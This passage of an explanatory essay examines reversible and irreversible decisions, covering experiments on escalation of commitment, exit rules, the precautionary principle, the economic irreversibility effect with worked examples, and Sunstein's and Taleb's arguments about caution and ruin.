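Thinking in real options might make people more willing to stop a project, because the calculation draws their attention to stopping, or less willing, because a failing project can always seem to lead to something else. Poerink tested this on 64 Dutch students with a background in finance, who each had an imaginary €100,000 and decided whether to invest it in a pocket-sized e-reader. One group used net present value, the standard method of adding up expected income in today's money. The other used a real-options calculation, which also puts a value on the right to stop. Both groups knew they could sell the technology at any time for 60% of the investment.

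Poerink paid one student in ten according to the results, at €1 for every imaginary €10,000. More than 95% of the students invested. They then read that competitors had entered the market and that expected income had fallen sharply, which made stopping clearly the better choice on the figures. The students using net present value were significantly more likely to escalate than those using real options. Escalation was also more common among students who strongly disliked losses.

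The result comes from a master's thesis and an exercise of 10 to 15 minutes. It also doesn't test Adner and Levinthal's main argument, because the students were given the probabilities and cash flows and the right answer was clear, while real managers rarely get such a clear signal to stop. The real-options group also had instructions for valuing a sale, so people may simply stop more often when asked to work out what stopping is worth. That would fit an explanation from a 2009 study by Denison, cited in *Behavioral Biases in Capital Budgeting*, that real-options analysis brings abandonment to mind more easily.

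Other experiments partly support this finding. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) reports several studies in which people escalated less, and took later bad news more seriously, if they had received the first information about a project in real-options form. Poerink also discusses a 2006 study by Tiwana and colleagues with the opposite result, in which managers were more willing to continue a failing project when it contained options. But those were mostly options to grow, while Poerink's students were valuing an option to stop. A team told that it can back out may therefore behave quite differently from one told that the project could lead to something.

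### "We can always change it later"

The objection that the label excuses haste concerns the start of a decision. Habibi has seen engineers use "We can always change it later" to justify too little analysis. The change then turns out to need a six-month migration that nobody wants to prioritise. He therefore distinguishes whether a team can reverse a decision from whether it will, given how its organisation really works. Reversing a decision means admitting a mistake, and somebody has to champion it. Leaving the decision in place is a small nuisance to many people, while the work of changing it would fall on a few. His examples include a "temporary" solution that had been running for three years.

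The phrase ends scrutiny because it works as a reply to every objection. It implies that somebody will fix whatever turns out to be wrong, without specifying who or when. The person applying the label is also likely to be the person who proposed the decision and wants it to go ahead. A manager who calls a plan a two-way door can move faster and, under Bezos's scheme, avoids senior scrutiny. If the plan fails, a successor may have to undo it.

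Very little evidence supports this beyond Habibi's own experience. The point about avoiding senior scrutiny is an inference from Bezos's description of Amazon, and the escalation experiments show that people fail to stop, not that the words "two-way door" make them hurry. A company could check the objection by listing the decisions it had called two-way and later regretted, then counting how many it reversed.

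Defenders can fairly answer that people can misuse any good idea, as McGrath and colleagues say of real options. Someone who wants to block a plan can just as easily call it a one-way door. Whether haste or obstruction is the greater danger probably depends on who applies the label and whether anyone checks it.

### Exit rules

The least demanding remedy is to write down an exit path, though this doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Habibi recommends recording what would make the team reconsider, the steps needed to undo the decision and how much work they would take. A team that can't describe the steps has probably underestimated them. Doing this for minor choices, such as button colours, would bring back the bureaucracy that Bezos complained about, so it makes sense only where a reversal would take real work.

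Setting a stopping date and criterion in advance puts more pressure on people to act. *Equity Stakes and Exit*, a laboratory study, supports this indirectly. Participants who received a failing venture's income and decided when to close it discounted bad news and stayed too long, while those without such stakes left at nearly the best time. The study suggests automated decision rules as one way to reduce the delay. Another is to have someone else judge the project. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found conditional support in a working organisation for having one person start a project and another later decide on it. Changing the decision maker does not always help, however. Boulding and colleagues found it better to keep the original one when the first information came in real-options form.

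Adner and Levinthal accept that strict deadlines and milestones help companies stop projects, but warn that they also make companies miss discoveries. Suppose ten projects miss their targets, and each would cost another 10 units to continue. If continuing would lead one of them to an unexpected use worth 60, stopping all ten saves 40, but if that use is worth 200, stopping them loses 100. They therefore think real options suit a foreign factory or a licence better than open-ended research, where much of the value may come from things nobody planned. One compromise would be to keep the deadline fixed and let a team with a new goal compete with other projects for new funding.

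Rehearsing a reversal tests whether it works. An earlier rehearsal might have warned Sonos that it wouldn't be able to restore its old app. The rehearsal has to include other people's later changes, because Waghmare and Sufi found that a simple restoration can erase them. But a company that rehearses a reversal successfully may still never carry it out.

These remedies deal with one decision or project. For a series, somebody has to review the combined effect of the steps from time to time, and the company has to limit how many steps depend on one another. Small steps can also lead out of lock-in. Habibi recommends building a replacement beside the old system and moving users across gradually, so that the team can reverse each move. Sydow and colleagues argue that how hard it is to get out depends on what created the lock-in. People will give up a shared rule if they are confident that everyone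 else will too. Years of accumulated skill don't transfer easily, and the company may have to subsidise the new approach until it catches up.

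## How the rule compares with the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain. Many environmental treaties and laws contain a version of it. Like the two-door rule, several versions depend on whether people can undo the damage. But the principle mainly concerns harm to others, whereas Bezos was advising a company that bears most of the losses from its own mistakes.

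### Weak and strong forms

Governments adopted the best-known weak form in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for inaction, but a government can still reject a measure as too expensive.

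The Wingspread Statement of 1998, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, is a strong form of the precautionary principle. It covers any activity that raises threats of harm to health or the environment, reversible or not, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public". International law has not gone that far. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach may help in interpreting a treaty, but did not accept that it reverses the burden of proof.

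| | Two-door rule | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers caution | A decision that is both consequential and nearly irreversible | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | A threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Who must prove what | Nobody has a formal burden, though proposers must persuade senior executives | Opponents of protection need a better argument than scientific uncertainty | The proponent must show that the activity is safe enough |
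| Who bears the harm | Mostly the company that decides | Mostly the public and later generations | Mostly the public and later generations |
| What caution demands | Slow deliberation, after which the company may go ahead | Affordable protection without waiting for certainty | Protective measures, which may include stopping the activity |

Caution can mean opposite things under the two approaches when harm is already under way. Suppose a factory may be poisoning a river, and a filter would cost €10 million that the owner could never get back. For the owner, buying the filter is a one-way door, so Bezos's advice is to decide slowly. Under Principle 15, doubt about the poison is no reason to wait, because the river may not recover. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this second approach "act, then learn", rather than "wait and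 learn".

An American law that Sunstein discusses, the National Environmental Policy Act, is closer to Bezos's advice. It requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Courts have insisted that agencies do this before making the commitment. Once an agency has considered the commitment, it may go ahead.

Who bears the harm also affects whether a review seems worthwhile to the team. If a reversal would take the team 10 days and its customers 90, the total of 100 days is well above the 50-day break-even point in the earlier review example, but the team will skip the review unless it counts the customers' time. A company has some incentive to count it, since customers can leave, but less incentive to count harm to people who live downstream of its factory and often can't move away.

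### The irreversibility effect

Economists have a separate argument for caution that doesn't depend on who bears the harm. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

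Suppose a government can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Developing it now is irreversible and yields 4 in the first period and 10 in the second, for a total of 14. Preserving it yields nothing in the first period. In the second, the land has a 1/4 chance of being worth 30 as wilderness and a 3/4 chance of being worth nothing as wilderness, and the government will learn which before it decides again.

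A government that waits can preserve the wilderness if it proves to be worth 30 and develop it if not. Waiting is therefore worth 1/4 × 30 + 3/4 × 10 = 15, more than the 14 from developing now. A planner who looks only at averages would value the wilderness at 7.5, less than the 10 from developing later. That planner would value waiting at only 10 and choose to develop now. The advantage of keeping a choice open when more information is coming is called the irreversibility effect.

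Quasi-option value is the value of being able to make the later choice with that information. Here it is 5, the difference between 15 and 10. But waiting gives up the 4 that early development would have yielded, so the net gain is 1. If early development had yielded 6, the government should have gone ahead, even though the quasi-option value would still have been 5. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

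Now suppose the government can undo the development at a cost of *R*. If it develops at once, it collects 4. There is a 3/4 chance that the wilderness turns out to be worthless, in which case the government keeps the development and collects another 10. Otherwise it pays *R* to restore the wilderness, which is worth 30. Developing at once is therefore worth 4 + 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × (30 − *R*), or 19 − *R*/4, which exceeds the 15 from waiting whenever *R* is below 16. This is good support for the two-door rule, since a low reversal cost favours acting at once.

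The example assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. But companies often learn only by trying something, which is Bezos's argument for experiments. If people could discover the value of the wilderness only by developing some of the land, waiting would be worth only 10, and a pilot might be best even though it is irreversible. Developing a tenth of the land yields 0.4 now. If that reveals the wilderness's value and all values are proportional to area, the second period yields an average of 14.5. The total is 14.9, more than developing everything at once would yield.

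### When future knowledge calls for caution now

In the land example, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for preservation. Pollution is more complicated because today's emissions add to later damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a society that consumes a possibly toxic product in two periods. The later damage depends on how much has accumulated, and research may reveal before the second period how toxic the product is. They asked whether the prospect of better research should make the society consume less now.

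Better information later has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. It lets them adjust their later consumption to the real danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future exposure more variable, because that exposure will depend on what they learn, and prudent people respond by setting more aside. Gollier and his colleagues found that the second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If *v* gives the value people place on consumption, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, and the condition is *P* > 2*A*.

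For a common type of function, with constant relative risk aversion γ, *A* = γ/*c* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*c* at consumption *c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition cannot be assumed to hold. It also determines how better information affects consumption only for a particular family of value functions, for small risks, or when the damage can take just two levels. For other value functions, with no restriction on the type of risk, better information can raise or lower consumption.

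The case for caution is stronger if society can't remove the toxic product faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no learning to the most learning cut early consumption from 10 to less than 2 with this constraint, and to 4 without it. With γ = 2 and the constraint, extra learning slightly reduced consumption at one point and increased it at another.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the effect holds more widely than this suggests. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. The simulation with γ = 2 partly supports them, because caution was sometimes right even though the condition failed. Still, expecting to know more next year is not by itself a reason for a manager to hold back. It also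 matters what the company would lose by waiting and whether acting now would make a later mistake worse.

### Irreversible losses from precaution

Sunstein first objects that every act is "irreversible" in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it hardly calls for a special principle. On this view, irreversibility matters mostly because it makes a serious harm more serious, so anyone who invokes it also needs a way to judge how serious the harm is.

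This objection applies to Evans and Yoong's single yes-or-no question, because permanently deleting a worthless file would fail their test, but not to Bezos's original wording, which leaves out trivial acts.

Sunstein also argues that precaution causes irreversible losses of its own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. Climate policy is his main example. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and the judge Richard Posner has described early emissions cuts as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But the money spent on equipment for those cuts cannot be recovered, and the cuts may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. Irreversibility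 does not settle the question for Sunstein, so he compares the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. He concludes that the losses from climate change justify more investment in cutting emissions.

This objection applies equally to the two-door rule. If the developer's offer in the land example expired after the first period, waiting would be worth only 7.5, because the government could no longer build if the wilderness proved worthless. Developing at once would be worth 14. Both options would be one-way doors, and advice to decide slowly would steer the government towards the worse one. Jassy's "closing windows" therefore weaken the case for Bezos's advice to slow down at one-way doors.

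Some losses don't fit on a single scale. Sunstein points out that people who mourn an extinct species mean that it was unique and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing, not only that it would be expensive to replace. In the land example, *R* can stand for rebuilding a forest, but it has no obvious value for a lost species.

### Ruin, where trial and error fails

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the best reply to Sunstein in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They would keep the strong form of the principle only for ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, so the principle no longer forbids everything. For example, they would allow small amounts of nuclear power because they consider its risks local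 and well studied. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread irreversibly.

Taleb and colleagues' central argument is that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the error: "local failure serves as information for improvement. Global failure does not." Small risks also accumulate. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin at each exposure, 10,000 independent exposures bring the total chance to 63%. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the risk keeps recurring at much the same level. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance would never exceed 1 in 5,000.

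Taleb and his colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But if acting and refraining each carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them. Somebody then has to compare the probabilities, as Sunstein would. Their main case, genetically modified crops, is also contentious. The Parrott Lab, a crop-science group, objects that their account of how a modified gene could lead to worldwide starvation ignores biological constraints. These are strong objections to how they apply their argument, but they don't refute its central claim that nobody can rely on correcting a mistake when the first one would be ruinous.

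A company can face ruin on its own scale. A company that staked everything on Bezos's bet, which has a 10% chance of success, would fail nine times in ten. Suppose a company makes 50 one-way decisions, each with a 2% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving them all is about 36%, even if a careful review found every one worthwhile. Deliberating slowly may lower the risk of each decision, but the two-door rule doesn't limit the total risk. But a bankruptcy is usually a local failure, and competitors can learn from it. Taleb and his colleagues leave it to individuals whether to "bet the farm", so they would object less than Bezos would to a founder who risks only the founder's own company.

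### Decisions that only the company can reverse

A decision that is a two-way door for a company can be a one-way door for everyone else. A manufacturer can stop selling a chemical within a day, but it can't remove what its customers have already absorbed. Gollier and colleagues recall that around 1970 people still doubted that asbestos caused some cancers. The danger of asbestosis, a lung disease, seems to depend on how long someone is exposed, so withdrawing the product prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. The manufacturer also can't count on noticing the mistake early, because diseases of this kind can take decades to appear.

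The two-door rule does not require a company to count other people's losses when it judges how hard a decision is to reverse, though a conscientious company can. The people exposed to those losses have no part in choosing the label. The strong form of the precautionary principle addresses this by requiring the proponent to produce the evidence. This remedy can also be abused. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit a lack of scientific evidence and that governments can use the principle for protectionism.
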